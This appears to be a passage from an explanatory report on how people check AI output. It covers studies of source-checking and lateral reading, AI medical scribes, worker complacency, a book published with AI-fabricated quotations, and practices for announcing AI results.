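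An experiment with videos also shows the value of looking at the source. AI help made people 10.5% faster at finding information in short videos and 25% faster in long ones. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points among people who watched the part of the video that contained the answer, and by 29 to 32 points among those who didn't. People's confidence stayed about the same even when they relied entirely on the AI.

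### Looking for independent sources

Opening a source doesn't help if the source is wrong. Professional fact-checkers and teachers therefore recommend lateral reading, which means leaving a page to check its claims and publisher against independent sources. This is harder than it sounds, and simply searching the web can make people more likely to believe something false.

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. People could question the chatbot, press a button to search Google or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy, but consulting another AI did. People rarely opened the chatbot's sources, which made up only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited.

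The choice of questions may explain why searching didn't help. The researchers chose subjects on which web pages conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading ones in the search results. For example, it named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person, when the correct answer at the time was Suriname. Someone who searched could easily find a page that seemed to confirm the error. People also decided when to search, and may have searched mainly when they found a question hard.

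Yazan and colleagues cite two earlier studies with mixed results. In one, people answered medical questions with a chatbot and could consult other sources. Searching the web made them more accurate and less likely to agree blindly with it, but people with the chatbot were still less accurate overall than people without AI. In the other, which consisted of five experiments on news, searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true, and people with poor digital skills were especially likely to find unreliable results. *Althea* (2026), which tests an AI fact-checking assistant, offers the explanation that people struggle to recognise which evidence matters and to reconcile sources that disagree.

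Lessons in lateral reading are meant to teach these skills, but they may change habits only slightly. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* describes a civics course in which 136 students had such lessons and 94 did not. Students reported how often they used lateral reading on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). The average rose from 3.36 to 3.54 among those who had the lessons and from 3.22 to 3.28 among the others. The extra gain of 0.12 points is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

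The lessons seem to have helped most with asking who publishes a website. The score for this habit rose from 3.01 to 3.53, compared with 2.76 to 2.97 in the other group. Checking information against another source hardly changed. These are students' reports of their own habits when researching schoolwork, and they don't show whether the students judged claims more accurately.

The course taught students about websites, but a chatbot's answer can combine many of them, so a reader may have to look up several publishers to check one paragraph. Technion's *Who says that's true?* reports that 30 people researching everyday questions about science, health and food checked information differently when it came from AI. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute school lesson that applies lateral reading to chatbots. This is a sensible recommendation, but Mah does not test whether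 the method works on AI answers.

### Writing an answer first

People can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they can compare the two. In the Yale study of clinical notes (Talwalkar, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*), all 104 first-year medical students examined an actor who played a patient and then wrote a note themselves. Forty-seven volunteers then received a note on the same examination from an AI scribe, a program that turns the audio of a consultation into a medical note. They could revise their own notes in light of it. Trained raters scored both versions from 0 to 100 on ten elements, without knowing which was which.

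The only notable change was a fall in the average score for the "chief complaint", the patient's main reason for coming, from 69.1 to 59.6. A full score required the duration of the symptoms, which only eight of the 47 AI notes gave in that section. Some students apparently shortened their own notes to match the AI's style and lost a detail they had recorded correctly.

Nine of the 12 students with the lowest original scores improved, while eight of the 12 with the highest got worse. Much of this could be chance, because unusually low and high scores tend to move towards the average when people repeat a task.

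Talwalkar suggests that writing first may have protected the quality of the notes. The study can't confirm this, because no group saw the AI's note first. Writing first takes as much time as working without AI, so it suits training and important judgments better than routine work. Two-thirds of the students said the AI note would be helpful as a first draft, which is how doctors normally use AI notes.

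### What experts have to catch

Doctors are supposed to review the notes that AI scribes write, and one comparison suggests how much they may have to correct. HealthDay (2026) reports that 30 raters compared notes from 11 AI scribes with notes from 18 people on five standard primary care cases, and the AI notes scored lower on all five. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI notes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

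This comparison doesn't show how many of the faults a doctor would catch. A missing symptom may be harder to notice than a wrong one, because nothing on the page looks odd. A doctor who was in the room might remember it, but an expert who sees only the finished note would have to compare it with the recording. To measure the value of expert review, researchers would need to plant errors and omissions in AI notes, give the notes to doctors working under normal time pressure and count how many of the faults they corrected.

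### Why workers skip checks

Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, studied why service workers accept AI output without checking it. They ran six role-playing experiments with 1,370 people, including 160 retail workers. In the first, participants played marketing agency employees deciding whether to accept four AI-written social media posts for a clothes shop. Two posts were wrong. One said the shop was open all day and night, and the other promised free shipping on every order, when it applied only to orders over $50.

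The researchers told some participants to verify the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts. People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, meaning they neglected to check the AI's work. Each extra point of complacency was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of accepting the post with the wrong hours and 1.6 times the odds of accepting the shipping post. Complacency was not significantly associated with accepting the two correct posts.

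The experiment with retail workers had a similar result. An AI summary of customer reviews said that shoppers liked the choice of colours, which the reviews never mentioned. Workers who reported more complacency were more likely to accept the summary. Neither their retail experience nor their effort to learn about AI made a significant difference to their complacency.

These results are weaker than they may seem. Le and Kunz analysed how accountable people felt, and careful people may feel more accountable regardless of their instructions. This feeling had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted the false output, and an effect appeared only through self-reported complacency. Axios summarised the finding as workers not checking because nobody was paying attention to errors, but the researchers did not observe real workplaces.

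Two of the other experiments suggest when accountability matters most. In one on processing a refund, feeling unaccountable was most strongly related to complacency when the task was complicated and people had several other urgent tasks. In the other, an AI-written letter blamed a customer's home power supply for a broken television, although the technician's report pointed to a possible manufacturing fault. Complacent people were more inclined to trust the incorrect letter if the company judged them on following procedures, but not if it judged them on the outcome. A company may therefore gain little by only requiring staff to tick a box marked "reviewed".

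Responsibility can also become unclear when companies treat software as a colleague. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group study in which listing AI systems as employees made human workers sloppier.

Surveys suggest that weak checking is common. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of more than 1,000 American workers said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. The company behind the survey sells an AI tool for writing résumés, and workers may not admit how little they check. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* describes research in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had presented AI material as their own. A manager who doesn't know that AI supplied a figure has less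 reason to ask where it came from.

### When checking takes longer than the work

The main objection to heavy checking is that it can use up the hours AI saves, as Axios warns without giving figures. Whether it does depends on how long each check takes. Suppose a report with 20 claims takes three hours to write by hand, or 30 minutes with AI. At two minutes a claim, as Illingworth estimates, checking everything takes 40 minutes, so the worker still saves almost two hours. At ten minutes a claim, checking takes 200 minutes, which is longer than writing the report by hand. The two methods take equally long when each check takes seven and a half minutes.

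If the worker spends ten minutes checking each of the five most important claims and skips the other 15, the whole job takes 80 minutes. This is reasonable if errors in those 15 would do little harm, but the worker shouldn't tell readers that the report has been fully checked.

AI scribes may reduce burnout as well as save time. *AI notetakers reduce doctor burnout, Yale study finds* (Yale Daily News, 2025) reports that the share of clinicians with burnout in a multicentre study fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. If doctors had to replay every consultation to check the notes, they would probably lose much of that relief. If they don't check at all, some patients' records will lack important details. A hospital could ask doctors to check only a few items from memory, such as medicines, allergies and how long the symptoms have lasted, and audit a random sample of complete notes.

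Sometimes checking takes as long as the original work because the checker has to repeat it. AI then saves no time, though it may still improve the result by suggesting something the person missed.

### A book that went to a fact-checker

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out on 12 May 2026 with false quotations that AI had supplied. Six days later he acknowledged "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes", after The New York Times asked him about more than half a dozen in the sections its reporters reviewed (*Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*). He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research. He said he had marked in his notes which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher.

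The quotations were wrong in different ways:

- The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she had never made the statement about AI that the book attributed to her.
- Two quotations supposedly from a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett did not appear in it, and she said they were also wrong about emotions.
- A quotation from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was genuine but came from a radio interview, not from the book that Rosenbaum cited.
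- A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre began with his real words and continued with words that he had not used.

A fact-checker who asks only whether a quotation sounds right could miss every error except perhaps those in the Barrett quotations. McIntyre said the ideas in the quotations reporters showed him were consistent with his work. Asking Broussard whether she said the words attributed to her would not have exposed the error, because only the source was wrong. To catch every error, someone had to look for each quotation in the source the book cited.

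Kyle Orland of Ars Technica pointed out that traditional fact-checkers are used to assuming that writers copy direct quotations word for word. They may therefore focus on whether a quotation is fair or in context. Assuming exact copying made sense when a writer had the source open, but it fails when a chatbot supplies the words. Marking a claim as AI-generated helps only if the fact-checker then checks it differently.

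Rosenbaum told Ars Technica that the fact-checking had worked "incredibly effectively, but not a hundred percent". This could be true. If his notes had contained 70 false quotations and the fact-checker had caught 90% of them, seven would have remained. But neither he nor the publisher has said how many errors the check caught, so readers can't tell how effective it was. It is also unclear whether he had marked all the false quotations.

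The book had a foreword by a Nobel Peace Prize winner and endorsements from several well-known journalists. Endorsers usually read a manuscript for its argument and don't trace its quotations, so their praise is poor evidence of accuracy. *Wired* published an excerpt and said that its staff had verified every quotation in it. Reporters at The New York Times found the errors largely by asking the people quoted, which the author or publisher could have done before publication.

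Rosenbaum has suggested that publishers require a traceable source for each quotation. Even a simple search can reveal some problems. Columbia Journalism Review describes a new British book that appeared to contain invented quotations and still seemed to have "ChatGPT" in the web addresses of some citations.

### Practices for announcing AI results

An organisation that announces an AI result can make errors easier to find, even though it may have an incentive to skip the checks. Five practices would each help with a different problem.

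| Practice | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Release prompts and full outputs | Human edits, omitted warnings and help in the prompt | Failed attempts that nobody released |
| Report all attempts | How far the publisher selected its successes | Which of the successes are wrong |
| Have a named specialist check first | Errors that an expert can recognise | Errors outside the specialist's field |
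| Arrange independent replication | Faults in the publisher's data, code or method | Mistakes that both teams share |
| Keep a public log of corrections | What changed, when and why | Errors that nobody has reported |

The case for these practices rests on reasoning and past episodes, not on trials comparing announcements with and without them. The closest trial, by Adams and colleagues, examined the wording of press releases and did not test any of the five practices.

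Releasing the prompt and full output would have shown whether Gemini wrote the description in Google's cheese advertisement. If only the company can use a model, outsiders can read the prompt and output but can't run the prompt again. Even with a public model, a second run may give a different answer, so the publisher should also state the model's version and settings.

The number of attempts changes how readers should interpret a success. A model that solved ten of 20 problems is probably worth trying on the next one, while a model that solved ten of 10,000 will probably fail. OpenAI gave readers the number of attempts for its October 2026 manuscripts. A publisher also has to define an attempt, because 100 runs on one problem could count as one attempt or 100.

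Asking a specialist to check a claim is often the easiest safeguard, and it would have caught the false claim about the Erdős problems. If the specialist is named, readers can judge whether that person knows the subject and is independent of the company. Being named may also make the specialist more careful. The experiments by Le and Kunz are consistent with this, but they used imaginary office tasks, not expert reviews. The company should also say in its announcement what the specialist checked, since a specialist may approve a proof's main idea without approving every step.

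Replication costs more but depends less on trust. Others were able to check the Riemann hypothesis proof independently because Anthropic's mathematician released the code. For an expensive experiment, a publisher could pay another team to repeat the most important part before the announcement.

A correction log reaches only people who return to the original page, so the publisher also needs to post the correction wherever it made the claim. It needs to keep a record of the original wording too, so that readers can see what was wrong.

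The objection about time is weaker for publishers than for individual users. If 10,000 readers each spent two minutes checking an announcement, that would take more than 330 hours in total, and most would lack the knowledge to find a subtle error. A specialist can check it better for all of them in one working day before publication. Long checks would also delay correct results, but a company can avoid much of that delay by first releasing the result to specialists, labelled as unchecked, and advertising it to the public only after they report back.
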